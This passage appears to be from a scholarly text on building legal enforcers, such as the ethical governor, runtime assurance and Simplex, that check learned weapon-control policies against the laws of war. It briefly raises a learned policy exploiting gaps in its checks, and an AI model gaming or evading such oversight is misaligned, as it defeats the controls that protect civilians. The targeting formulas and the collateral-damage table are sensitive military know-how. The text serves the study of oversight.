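R1 needs the least judgement, because someone drew the boundary before the mission and the enforcer compares coordinates with it. R2 needs judgement in advance, when people decide which sites to protect and at what distance. R3 may need a great deal of judgement, but the operator supplies it for each strike, and the enforcer only checks whether the operator's answer has arrived and is still valid. R4 needs a judgement about each strike at the time of the strike, and the enforcer has nothing to look up.

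R4 nevertheless has the form of a safety property. A release with excessive expected harm violates the rule at a definite moment, and an automaton for the rule would need only one state, which accepts every release whose expected harm is not excessive. But Schneider requires that a machine be able to compute, for every input, whether a transition applies, and the entire difficulty of R4 is computing whether the expected harm is excessive.

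When a rule is hard to enforce, an enforcer can sometimes apply a stricter one instead. Schneider pointed out that a mechanism that enforces the stricter rule also enforces the original, though it also blocks some behaviour that the original allows. In the terms of Ligatti and colleagues, such an enforcer is still sound but no longer transparent. Much of the work of turning law into machine checks is choosing these stricter rules and deciding how much lawful action to give up.

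### Turning R2 into a check

R2 forbids weapon release within a set distance of a listed protected site, but it doesn't specify how to measure that distance. The machine check should measure from the predicted point of impact, because a gliding bomb can travel many kilometres and an aircraft far from a hospital can still hit it. It should measure to the nearest outer wall, because a hospital 120 metres long, listed as a single point at its centre, would otherwise lose up to 60 metres of its protection.

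With these choices, the enforcer refuses a release if

d < D + e

where d is the distance from the predicted impact point to the nearest wall, D is the protective distance for that type of weapon, and e is a margin for errors in navigation and aim. If D is 500 metres and e is 50, the enforcer refuses a release predicted to land 540 metres away. Several more decisions remain, and engineers shouldn't make all of them.

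| Decision | A possible choice | Who should make it |
|---|---|---|
| Protective distance D | A separate value for each weapon and fuse setting | Commander, advised by weapons specialists and lawyers |
| Error margin e | The largest error expected in that area, including under jamming | Engineers, from test data |
| Sites on the list | Every known medical, religious and cultural site in the area | Intelligence staff and lawyers, with the commander's approval |
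| Meaning of "release" | Any command that drops, launches or detonates a weapon, including an emergency jettison | Engineers, checked by lawyers |
| Loss of protection | No exception unless the commander changes the list | Commander, on legal advice |
| Missing or outdated list | Hold fire | Commander, before the mission |

In Schneider's example, the rule against sending a message after reading a file works only if its designers have identified every way the program can send messages, however obscure. The meaning of "release" needs the same attention. The legal category of attack is also wider than any list of release commands. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests the targeting decisions of language models, starts from the treaty definition of an attack as "acts of violence against an adversary, whether in offence or defence". If the policy deliberately flew the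 aircraft into a building, it would carry out an attack without releasing anything, and R2 would not apply.

Loss of protection is harder to check by machine. Under the Geneva Conventions, a hospital can lose its protection only if a party uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian role, and a warning has been ignored. An enforcer could try to recognise such acts from camera images, but it would then have to interpret what people are doing, why, and whether they received the warning. It is simpler to leave the exception out, so that the enforcer holds fire near every listed hospital and only the commander can remove one from the list. This rule is stricter than the law, so some lawful strikes will have to wait for the commander.

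The law protects hospitals equally whether or not they are on the list, but R2 protects only those on it. Even an enforcer that applies R2 perfectly therefore doesn't guarantee distinction, and the commander still has to verify targets.

A recent proposal would record such decisions in a legal instrument that software evaluates before each act. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that rules written only by the organisation deploying a system can limit what the system reaches but do not settle the authority under which it acts. In their design, each AI system belongs to an identified legal person, and a "legal interlock" checks its acts against the governing instruments, which in defence could include the mission plan. Matters that the instruments do not resolve go to a named person. The patrol aircraft's enforcer could use this referral as a third response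 in unclear cases near a hospital, holding fire while it waits. The design has not yet been validated empirically, and the paper lists this among the open questions, along with a formal specification and a threat model.

### A targeting system with the law built in

Kwik and colleagues went beyond single rules like R2 and set out to show that the central tests of targeting law can fit into the structure of an autonomous system. They started from the targeting cycle, the procedure US and NATO commanders use to analyse their goals, examine targets, compare available weapons, assign them, carry out the attack and assess the result. For each step, they identified the legal tests and the information these tests need.

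Two quantities recur. MA is the military advantage expected from a decision, meaning a particular combination of target, weapon and method of delivery. IH is the incidental harm expected to civilians. The main tests then become short formulas:

- **Proportionality:** a decision is legal if IH / MA ≤ p, where p is the threshold above which harm counts as excessive.
- **Choice of target:** if two targets offer about the same MA, choose the one with the lower IH.
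- **Minimisation:** among the available decisions, choose the one with the lowest IH / MA.

Further filters remove weapons that treaties prohibit and decisions that fall short of the commander's goals, which the system stores as minimum levels. The system then ranks what remains by military advantage.

The design's "cognitive" part, which may use neural networks, generates options, predicts their results and scores them. Its "reasoning" part applies the legal tests explicitly, so that people can see which test an option failed. To produce the scores, human annotators could rate many possible results, and a learned function could extend their ratings to new cases. The system weights each result's score by the result's probability. If a strike has a 90% chance of harming no civilians and a 10% chance of harm rated at 20, its IH is 2.

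Kwik and colleagues presented this as a position paper and did not claim that every module could be built. They sketched a verification method in which statistical tests would measure the accuracy of the cognitive part, and formal and legal analysis would examine the reasoning part.

The reasoning part resembles an enforcer, since it places explicit checks between a learned component and the weapon. But two of its tests, minimisation and the choice of target, require a comparison with alternatives, which an enforcer does not normally receive. The patrol aircraft's policy proposes only one release at a time. An enforcer could generate its own alternatives, but it would then be a second planner, with a planner's complexity. The policy could instead submit a list, but a bad strike would then pass both tests whenever everything else on the list was worse.

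The formulas also settle legal questions that the wording of the rules leaves open. Suppose p is 0.6, option A has an MA of 10 and an IH of 4, and option B has an MA of 4 and an IH of 2. Both are proportionate, with IH/MA ratios of 0.4 and 0.5. The minimisation formula selects A, which causes twice as much harm. That may be right if B would achieve too little, because the law lets commanders reject precautions that sacrifice too much advantage. But if B is enough for the mission, a lawyer could reasonably call A a failure to minimise harm.

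### Later work and a reversed formula

In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (2023), Zurek, Kwik and van Engers added a distinction module to their earlier design. The module removes options that target people or objects the law protects. They assumed for the paper that such a module exists. They expect it to be feasible soon for some tasks, such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones, and much harder for others, such as deciding whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities.

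Zurek and colleagues also divided military advantage into more specific values, such as ground gained and disruption of enemy activity, aiming to let a commander set a threshold for each and let the device revise its plan as information changes. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) had already reported an experimental verification of this kind of compliance controller. However, Zurek and colleagues say that the key difficulty is scoring the options for advantage and harm, and that balancing them afterwards is easier.

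Their 2023 paper also shows how easily a translation can go wrong. It correctly describes a decision as illegal if the harm is excessive relative to the advantage. But its printed formula reverses the effect of advantage, so a greater advantage can make an attack illegal. A decision passes if MA ≤ p × Civ, where MA is military advantage and Civ is a score that rises as harm to civilians falls. If p is 1 and two attacks cause the same harm, so that Civ is 5 for both, an attack with an advantage of 4 passes and one with an advantage of 6 fails.

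Two made-up cases are enough to find this error. Schneider recommends checking any formal version of an informal requirement by deriving its consequences, running it on scenarios, or building a prototype and watching what it does. Lawyers can take part without reading the formulas, because they only have to say whether each result is acceptable.

### Can a machine compute proportionality?

In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) credited constraint-based systems with mathematical certainty that a machine will never enter a forbidden state. But he held that distinction and proportionality are fundamentally difficult to assess, and therefore to turn into constraints, and that no known ethical governor could infer whether a response is proportionate. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) takes a milder view,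 in which proportionality means weighing detected threats against the risks of countermeasures in the current situation, usually with some form of human control.

Zurek and colleagues reply that people don't compute proportionality exactly either. Every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten. Few could quantify the difference between destroying a museum full of art and destroying a hotel with civilians inside, and reasonable commanders might disagree about whether to strike enemy leaders meeting in either building. The law allows for this because its test is whether a reasonable attacker could have made the same judgement in the circumstances. A machine would therefore only have to stay within the range of reasonable answers.

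This is a good reply to anyone who demands precision, but it gives the machine no way to determine where the range ends. The law doesn't specify a value for p, and p has no meaning without a scale for advantage and harm. If the annotators doubled all their scores for military advantage, every ratio would halve, and some attacks previously judged illegal would pass with p unchanged. Whoever writes the scoring instructions therefore helps decide what counts as excessive.

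How many people a blast will injure is a factual question, and investigators can sometimes compare the estimate with the outcome. Better sensors and models can improve such estimates, so this part of Nallur's objection may weaken with time. How much harm a given advantage justifies is a value judgement that no later observation can confirm or correct. Zurek and colleagues call the evaluation of options the most controversial element of their approach, so they and Nallur disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The remaining dispute is whether scores that people assigned earlier, to other cases, can replace a judgement about the current one. Zurek and colleagues leave open whether relying on such scores would count as human control. It would be unlikely to satisfy the ICRC, which insists that humans determine whether an attack is lawful.

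An enforcer for R4 can work without an answer. The simplest substitute refuses every release with any expected civilian harm. If the estimates are right, this rule is sound, because an attack that is expected to harm no civilians can't be disproportionate, but it also blocks many lawful attacks.

A fixed cap, such as no more than three expected civilian deaths, is neither sound nor transparent. It would permit an attack on an empty supply truck that was expected to kill three civilians, which would be excessive, and forbid a strike on the enemy's high command that was expected to kill five, which might be lawful. A cap that varies with the importance of the target, as in Arkin's collateral-damage table, comes closer to the law, but a person still has to choose the values in the table.

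The commander could instead set a cap for one mission, against one kind of target, in one area and for a few hours. A person then still makes the judgement, in advance, and the enforcer holds the machine to it. How well that judgement fits the strike depends on how much changes between the two. The enforcer can limit that change by letting the cap expire or by sending every case outside its terms to the operator.

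### Rules that a machine has only learned

A different approach would train the policy on lawful conduct until it behaves well, without writing the law into the software. Schieman, a philosopher at the US Military Academy, considered this option in *LAWS and the Law* (2022) after giving three reasons why following the law is harder than it looks.

Legal rules may require, permit or prohibit, and they range from specifying an exact act for an exact situation to being as abstract as a moral principle. Their meanings also shift, even when the text stays the same. Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" in attacks at sea or in the air, and how strict that rule is depends on how "reasonable" is read. Rules also depend on one another, which Schieman calls the problem of global reasoning. For example, a 1907 ban on killing "treacherously" came to be read as a ban on assassination,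 which nobody could tell from that sentence alone.

His most relevant example for R2 concerns medical vehicles. The Geneva Conventions protect vehicles marked with the red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles, even some that appeared to be giving life-saving care, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Applying either rule properly requires understanding why both exist and how much weight each carries in the situation.

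Schieman argues that training a machine on examples of lawful conduct wouldn't teach it that attacking civilians is always illegal. At best, it would learn a close approximation of that rule, and he sees a vast moral difference between a categorical prohibition and one that holds only other things being equal. He has some sympathy for the approach, because commanders want lawful behaviour and a trained machine could behave lawfully without representing any law. But nobody can inspect the trained function to confirm which kind of prohibition it contains, and learned patterns tend to fail in situations unlike the training data.

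Explicit enforcement answers this argument well where the rule refers to things the enforcer can look up. The patrol aircraft's policy may have learned only a tendency to avoid hospitals, but the enforcer applies R2 to every site on the list, in familiar situations and new ones. The log can also show which rule and which site caused the refusal. This partly meets Schieman's demand that a rule explain the behaviour and not merely match it, although neither the policy nor the enforcer understands the law.

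The answer to his three difficulties is weaker. Because rules vary, an enforcer applies the concrete prohibitions and leaves most abstract principles to people. It doesn't resolve shifting meanings, because people choose one meaning before the mission and the enforcer applies it even where another would fit better. For global reasoning, the enforcer can refuse any action that one of its rules forbids, but someone must have decided in advance which rule gives way when two require incompatible actions.

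Schieman's worry about approximation also applies when a rule refers to something that only a learned component can recognise. "Never attack a person who is surrendering" is as categorical as R2, and an automaton for it is just as easy to draw. But the people who will surrender can't be listed in advance, so a trained classifier would have to identify them from camera images, and the category it learned would again only closely resemble real surrender. The enforcer would apply the rule exactly, but it would not protect a surrendering person whom the classifier failed to recognise.

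## Checking a weapon release before it happens

Before a rule like R2 or R3 can stop a strike, designers have to decide where to place the check, in what order it tests the rules, and what the machine does after a refusal. Ronald Arkin, one of the researchers behind the readiness levels described earlier, developed an early answer at Georgia Tech that he called the ethical governor. *Machine Ethics*, an overview of the field, lists it as the earliest proposal for a practical governor of this kind for robots. Communications of the ACM reported that the US Army Research Office funded the project with a three-year, $300,000 grant, and that it was unclear whether the Defense Department would ever use the result.

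### The ethical governor step by step

The ethical governor is named after the governor on Watt's steam engine, which keeps the engine within set bounds. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes it as a bolt-on component between a robot's controller and its actuators. It checks only lethal actions. If the controller outputs one in the set of unethical responses, the governor replaces it with the null response, written ø, or with an acceptable alternative. In the notation used earlier, E(a, s) = ø for a forbidden release a.

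The governor stores each rule as a record, called a constraint, with seven fields:

- **Type:** a prohibition or an obligation.
- **Origin:** the laws of war or the rules of engagement.
- **Active:** whether the rule applies on this mission.
- **Brief description:** a short label for people to read.
- **Full description:** the text of the law or order.
- **Classification:** a group such as discrimination or proportionality, which sets the order of evaluation.
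- **Logical form:** the condition that the software evaluates.

For the ban on attacking cultural property, the logical form is `TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`. The software needs a true or false value for each part, so an evidence generator first combines the sensor data, the proposed action and mission data such as zone boundaries. It writes its findings to a shared list, for example "target within the kill zone" or "target near a medical facility", and recomputes the list each time the controller proposes an action. An interpreter then works through five checks:

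1. **Authority.** The robot must have authorisation to use lethal force, military necessity must exist, and a person must have assumed responsibility.
2. **Identification.** Certainty about the target must reach a threshold that people set before the mission. Below it, the robot can manoeuvre for a better look.
3. **Prohibitions.** Every active prohibition must evaluate to false. A single true one leads to a refusal.
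4. **Obligations.** At least one active obligation must evaluate to true.
5. **Proportionality.** The governor looks for the way of carrying out the strike that does the least civilian harm, and refuses if that harm is still too high for the importance of the target.

Prohibitions come before obligations, so an order to attack can never override a ban. The fourth check is stricter than the law, which permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. The governor blocks any lawful strike that no rule of engagement requires.

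After a refusal, a gate in front of the actuators blocks the weapon release and the robot continues its mission. The governor reports the violated constraint to the operator and to the robot's planner, the software that chooses routes and tasks, so that the planner can try something else. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor notifies friendly forces so they can take the person prisoner.

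In the fifth check, the governor searches through weapons and release positions, discards every position that breaks a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected harm. It therefore acts as the second planner that the design by Kwik and colleagues seemed to need to compare alternatives. An error in the search could produce a strike that the controller never proposed. An enforcer that applies only R2 and R3 avoids this danger because it can only block releases.

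### How much harm the governor tolerates

The governor uses a table to decide whether the remaining harm is too high. The table ranks the military necessity of destroying the target from 1 (low) to 5 (high), sorts the expected collateral damage into none, low, medium and high, and sets the most damage the governor may accept at each level of necessity.

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage the governor accepts |
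|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin's group invented these values for the demonstration, but they show how much the permitted damage depends on the target's level of necessity. Raising a target from level 2 to level 3 makes medium damage acceptable. At level 5 the table sets no limit unless the "high" category has its own upper bound, whereas proportionality applies to every target, however important. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that a human assigns the level of necessity. That person can therefore get a strike approved by ranking the target higher.

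### The cemetery and the convoy

The group demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, a program for simulating robot missions. A simulated uncrewed aircraft flew a set route over two zones where it could attack enemy units. Its controller proposed an attack on every enemy unit it identified, so there were attacks for the governor to block. The targets had a necessity of 2, so the table allowed only low collateral damage.

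In one scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside an attack zone, and the aircraft has identified them with confidence. But the governor classifies cemeteries as cultural landmarks, and the evidence places the soldiers near one, so the prohibition evaluates to true. The gate suppresses the release without the governor checking the obligations or the table, and the planner receives the reason.

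In the other scenario, an enemy convoy is between a hospital, an apartment building and a stationary taxi, a layout the readiness-level team later used as its example. No prohibition rules out the attack itself, and an obligation to engage enemy convoys applies, so the governor searches for a release position. It rejects one that would damage the hospital, which the law protects. It also rules out damaging the heavily populated apartment building, because that would be too much harm for this target. It then finds a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The table classes this as acceptable, and the governor allows the release.

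R2 might well have stopped that strike. It refuses any release predicted to land within a fixed distance of the hospital, even if the damage isn't expected to reach the building. That distance allows for errors in the damage estimate. The governor permits more attacks because it relies on its estimate without this margin.

The demonstration showed that the logic runs and gives the intended answers in these situations. It produced no error rates, and two clean runs are too few to give a useful one. Even if they were independent random trials, they would rule out only failure rates above 78%. Arkin and colleagues also assumed that the robot can accurately tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, an ability they call "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expect machines to surpass people at this eventually because of faster processing and more sensors. Arkin told Weng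 that the prototype was a proof of concept and that he never intended it for the field.

Arkin's group deliberately kept machine learning out of the demonstration because it feared the robot would begin to generalise its targets in the field. A governor at the end of the chain could check a learned policy in the same way, but the demonstration does not show how well this would work if the policy had learned in training to exploit gaps in the checks.

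The architecture includes one adaptive component, the "ethical adaptor", which imitates guilt. Each time a strike causes more damage than the robot estimated, the adaptor makes the robot less likely to release the weapon again in similar circumstances, until the robot stops engaging targets at all. The adaptor can only add restrictions, so it cannot permit a release that the governor forbids.

### A release under R2 and R3

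The patrol aircraft's two rules, both prohibitions, fit easily into the governor's format. The logical form of R2 is "the predicted impact point is less than D + e from a listed site", and that of R3 is "no valid authorisation exists for this target". With the values used earlier, D + e is 550 metres and an authorisation lasts 60 seconds. Suppose the operator authorises strikes on three trucks, at 14:00:00, 14:05:00 and 14:08:00.

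| Time of proposal | Target | Distance to nearest wall | Age of authorisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:35 | First truck | 620 m | 35 s | Permitted |
| 14:05:20 | Second truck | 530 m | 20 s | Refused under R2 |
| 14:05:45 | Second truck, further along the road | 640 m | 45 s | Permitted |
| 14:09:10 | Third truck | 900 m | 70 s | Refused under R3 |

At 14:05:20, the enforcer holds fire and reports the rule, the site and the two distances to the operator. The policy can propose the strike again 25 seconds later only if the refusal did not cancel the authorisation. The automaton for R3 cancels an authorisation when it permits a release, so designers must let both rules finish their checks before R3 changes state. If R3 cancelled the authorisation first and R2 then refused the release, the operator would have to authorise the strike on the same truck twice.

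A more dangerous error comes from missing evidence. Suppose the list of protected sites fails to load. The evidence generator then has no hospital to compare with the impact point, so it never writes "too close to a listed site". If the interpreter treats missing statements as false, as many logic programs do, the prohibition is not triggered and the release goes ahead. Designers can prevent this by making the enforcer permit a release only if the evidence includes both "clear of all listed sites" and "list loaded and current".

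### When holding fire is not safe

Holding fire satisfies R2, R3 and R4, but it is harmless only if nobody depends on the shot.

Defensive weapons are the clearest exception. According to Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018), the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems count as autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition when they run in "auto-fire" mode. If an enforcer wrongly stops such a system from firing at an incoming missile, the missile may kill the people the system protects. Asking an operator doesn't help if the missile arrives in 15 seconds and the operator takes 20 to respond.

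The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a similar case to Reisener and Lehr (2012), in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*. A robot detects the muzzle flash of a gun and immediately fires back at that spot. By the time a person had decided whether to return fire, the gunman would have moved, so a delay would have the same effect as a refusal.

Holding fire can also lead to deaths when the machine is attacking. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Sparrow writes that how much civilian harm is permissible depends partly on the consequences of not attacking at that moment, and these depend partly on whether the opportunity will return. For example, a truck carrying rockets may be on an empty road, two minutes from a town. If the enforcer wrongly refuses the strike, the rockets or a later strike among the houses may kill people.

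A simple comparison shows when caution is cheap. Let q be the probability that a proposed release is forbidden, H the harm it would do in that case, and L the harm of withholding it if it is in fact permitted. Holding fire causes less expected harm when

qH > (1 − q)L

For a patrol aircraft over a quiet coast, L is close to zero, so even a small doubt justifies holding fire. For a ship under attack, L may be as large as H, and holding fire then does less harm only if the release is more likely forbidden than not. A commander can use this comparison before the mission to decide what the enforcer should do when its information is incomplete, but not to justify attacking a protected hospital, which the law forbids whatever the gain.

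Once a weapon is in flight, holding fire can no longer protect civilians who walk into the target area. A weapon that still accepts commands could turn away, but it would need somewhere safe to go, such as empty ground that the enforcer had checked before release.

Designers therefore need to choose a fallback that suits the mission. The patrol aircraft can follow a doubtful target and leave the decision to its operator. A ship's defensive system has no time for that, so its commander would do better to limit in advance where and when it may fire. The commander could, for instance, restrict it to a sector without civilian traffic, where the enforcer should rarely need to block a shot.

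### Arkin and his critics

Sparrow considers the governor an inadequate answer to the problem of unlawful attacks because he thinks it treats ethics as clear rules in a clear order of priority, whereas ethical judgement depends on what an act means. Whether a killing is murder depends on intention, rights, legitimacy and justice, and he expects computers to remain unable to track such concepts for the foreseeable future. This is a good objection to calling the governor ethical. It applies less to R2, because people make the ethical judgement for R2 before the mission.

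He also doubts that a robot could refer difficult cases to a person. Waiting for an answer would sacrifice the speed and independence from radio links that make autonomous weapons attractive to militaries. He argues that a machine that can't be trusted to make ethical judgements can't be trusted to recognise when its judgements are unreliable.

The last step of that argument goes too far. An enforcer could refer every release with a civilian nearby, without assessing how difficult the case is. This would take up the operator's time with many easy cases, but the enforcer would need no moral insight. The argument does hold for cases without such a simple warning sign, as when a wounded soldier lying alone in a field looks like a soldier in ambush in the sensor data.

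Arkin responds by narrowing the task. He told Weng that nobody can yet capture all of human morality or all the laws of war, so his group encodes only the rules relevant to a particular mission, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. Arkin calls this "bounded morality" and would limit autonomous weapons to such missions and to high-intensity wars between states. Sparrow accepts much of this, since few civilians are present in submarine warfare or air combat, and tanks and aircraft have distinctive signatures. But he adds that a warship too badly damaged to fight may look the same on radar as one that is still a threat, so restricting where a weapon operates doesn't ensure that every military target there is lawful.

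Arkin and Sparrow disagree more deeply about the standard a robot should meet. Arkin compares the robot with human soldiers, who often behave badly in war, so a robot that killed fewer civilians would be an improvement. Sparrow replies that the standard for deliberate or negligent attacks on civilians is arguably perfection. Nobody could excuse killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other soldiers typically kill three. Arkin's case needs evidence that governed robots would do better than soldiers, and the MissionLab demonstration did not compare the two. In Communications of the ACM, Arkin favours a moratorium over a ban until such questions are resolved, and also suggests software that advises human soldiers on ethics.

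Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, attacks the comparison between Arkin's governor and that of a steam engine. An engine's owner has every reason to want its governor to work, but the designers and operators of a war robot also want to win, and a governor that restrained the robot would sometimes get in their way. Matthias argues that this conflict of interest makes effective control of the kind Arkin proposed impossible. He also holds that correcting deviations from a reference action leaves out conscience and dissent, and that the design confuses laws, rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules.

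Matthias gave Reisener and Lehr an example from the rules of engagement for Kosovo, which Arkin quotes in his book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack. Another makes enemy aircraft lawful targets while they fly over enemy territory, which he reads as including airliners under the control of the enemy's civil aviation authority. The rules look contradictory, but the governor could handle this particular conflict. If it stores the protection of civilians as a prohibition and the attack on enemy aircraft as an obligation, the prohibition comes first and the airliner is safe, provided the evidence identifies it as civilian.

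Matthias's questions about who writes and checks the rules are harder to answer. He says military officials draft the rules in secret and have an interest in interpretations that favour their own side. The program code is also secret, so neither the public nor the enemy, who has an interest in being treated lawfully, can confirm that it implements the rules. He would want public code, democratic control and independent designers.

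Arkin's design offers some transparency, since each constraint cites its origin and each refusal comes with a reason, but only people inside the force see them. He also told Communications of the ACM that militaries have reasons to obey the law, including war-crimes charges, the morale of their troops and the hostility of local people. The interests that Matthias describes therefore conflict only in part, and "impossible" seems too strong. Matthias's point about dissent still stands, because a soldier can refuse an immoral order, as some did in Nazi Germany, whereas an enforcer blocks only what its rule-writers have forbidden. It can stop a learned policy from attacking a hospital by mistake, but it can't prevent the attack if a commander has removed the hospital from the list of protected sites.

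### Rules with exceptions: SLEEC@run.time

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone et al., 2026) describes SLEEC@run.time, an enforcer for a richer form of rule. SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. A SLEEC rule consists of a default response followed by exceptions. A response can also have a delay, or a deadline with a substitute response if the machine misses it. For a doubtful weapon release, a rule might be "ask the operator within ten seconds, otherwise hold fire".

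The team's shorter paper, *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), uses a firefighting drone as its example. The drone sounds an alarm when its camera starts. If a person is nearby, it flies home instead, unless the temperature exceeds 35 degrees, which suggests a fire.

| Person nearby? | Above 35 degrees? | Required response |
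|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound the alarm |
| No | Yes | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | No | Fly home |
| Yes | Yes | None |

The enforcer runs the rules as an abstract state machine. Each state of this machine is a collection of data, such as the temperature, the time of day and whether a person is nearby, whereas the automaton for R3 has two named states. Each transition has the form "if this condition holds, make these updates", and all updates in a step happen together. A translator turns each SLEEC rule into nested conditions of this form, and engineers can check them for conflicts before use. A simulator then executes the same model while the robot operates.

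The model runs inside a monitoring loop. A monitor converts sensor readings into conditions, for example by reporting a room as too warm at 26 degrees. When a condition changes, the enforcer runs one step of the model to get the required responses. An executor translates these into tasks and sends them to the robot, whose own software carries them out in place of earlier plans. Because the model is separate from the robot's program, people can upload a revised model while the system runs.

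SLEEC@run.time would not be enough for a weapon, because it reacts to changed conditions and relies on the robot to obey the tasks it receives. De Sanctis and colleagues list a system that fails to fulfil its obligations among the ways to end up in an ethically unacceptable state. The governor stands between the controller and the actuators, so it can stop a release it refuses. A weapon using SLEEC@run.time would also need a gate that blocks every release until the model permits it.

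The order of the exceptions can also be a trap. In the table for the drone, the temperature makes no difference unless a person is nearby, because a later exception counts only if all the earlier ones apply. Suppose someone wrote the patrol aircraft's rules like this:

- IF the policy proposes a release THEN permit it
- UNLESS no valid authorisation exists IN WHICH CASE hold fire
- UNLESS the impact point is too close to a listed site IN WHICH CASE hold fire and alert the operator

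If the authorisation is valid and the impact point is 530 metres from a hospital, the first exception does not apply, so the model never evaluates the second and permits the strike. Joining the two conditions with "or" in a single exception fixes this. The mistake is easy to miss because the faulty version reads naturally in English, but a lawyer who worked through a case like this one would find it.

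To evaluate the enforcer, De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for a robot that helps diabetes patients with exercise and meals, and revised them after interviewing four academic experts. They then ran 750 test cases with random conditions and simulated perception. The enforcer gave the expected response every time, which by the rule of three puts its error rate below about 0.4% for similar cases. Because the expected responses came from the same rules, the result is evidence that the rules were translated correctly into software, but not that the rules are right or that real sensors would report the conditions correctly.

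The team also tried one rule on a real humanoid robot, although that prototype does not yet implement the delays and deadlines. All these cases are civilian, and none includes an opponent who tries to deceive the sensors.

The enforcer added an average of 76.1 milliseconds between a change in conditions and the robot receiving the response. The delay was at most 93 milliseconds in 99% of cases and 104 in the slowest. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds on average, and processing and passing messages between programs took most of the remaining time. In further tests with 110 artificial rule sets, doubling the number of clauses roughly quadrupled the evaluation time.

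A delay of this size is manageable for a weapon release. An aircraft flying at 100 metres per second covers about 8 metres in 76 milliseconds, and engineers could add that distance to the margin e in R2. The delay matters more for R1, because an enforcer that checks the boundary ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each check, and the slowest response took longer than that.

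## Keeping a learned controller inside physical limits

To uphold R1, the boundary rule, an enforcer must sometimes steer the aircraft itself, because refusing a steering command doesn't turn the aircraft around. It must also be able to take control to enforce limits on altitude, g-force and distance to other aircraft. Aviation engineers call this runtime assurance. They put a monitor and a trusted fallback around a controller that nobody can fully verify, which can be a human pilot or a learned policy.

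### A simple controller behind a complex one

Many of these designs follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. An advanced controller flies the aircraft well but may have faults, so the design pairs it with a baseline controller that flies less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A decision module, which they also verify, switches between the two. Crenshaw (2008) treats Simplex as a general way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

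Let S be the set of all situations from which the baseline controller can keep the aircraft within its limits. The decision module only has to check whether a command would keep the aircraft in S, not whether the command is a good one. In every control cycle, it predicts the situation the aircraft would be in one cycle later if it followed the advanced controller's command. If that situation is in S, the module passes the command through. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over while the aircraft is still in S. An aircraft that starts in S therefore never leaves it, provided the predictions are right, and developers can retrain the advanced controller without redoing the proof.

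*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes ambitious behaviour, but its authority over the physical system depends on the monitor. The baseline controller doesn't need to match the learned controller's abilities. For R1, it only has to be able to turn the patrol aircraft round, not carry out a patrol.

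Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in traditional Simplex, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. The patrol aircraft's first close approach to the boundary would then end its mission. Designers can let the learned policy resume, but only after the aircraft has moved some distance back from the boundary. If the module switched back at the same point where the baseline controller took over, the two controllers could alternate several times a second.

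### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on the F-16 since September 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. When it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying into terrain and classes 98% of these as preventable.

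Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Popular Science reported two of these rescues, both over Nevada and about six months apart. In both cases, the pilots had lost consciousness under high g-forces and could not have responded to a warning.

Air Combat Command says the system must prevent collisions but activate only when necessary. These requirements conflict because a late recovery leaves less room for error, while an early one interrupts low flying that the pilot has under control. A sudden takeover is tolerable here because it should be rare and because a pilot about to hit the ground gains nothing by continuing.

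The Auto GCAS record is good evidence that a narrow automatic fallback can work in service for years, but weaker evidence about supervising a learned policy. Pilots don't want to hit the ground, whereas a policy that earns reward near a boundary may repeatedly push against it. Terrain also doesn't move, and a count of rescues omits crashes the system failed to prevent. Defence Blog notes that pilots can override Auto GCAS, but an enforcer for R1 must not give the learned policy an override.

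### Changing a command as little as possible

For aircraft that have to operate close to their limits, engineers have developed filters that adjust a command instead of replacing the controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, covers both approaches. It notes that methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically arrived years or decades after the controllers themselves. Both approaches let people use a new controller before those methods exist.

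Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, give a common form of the filter. Let h be a measure of how far the aircraft is inside a limit, positive inside and zero at the edge. Out of all the available commands u, the filter picks the one closest to the desired command u_des that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes under the command. On the right, α is a function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The margin can therefore shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all at the edge. If there is always an available command that meets the condition, h is called a control barrier function.

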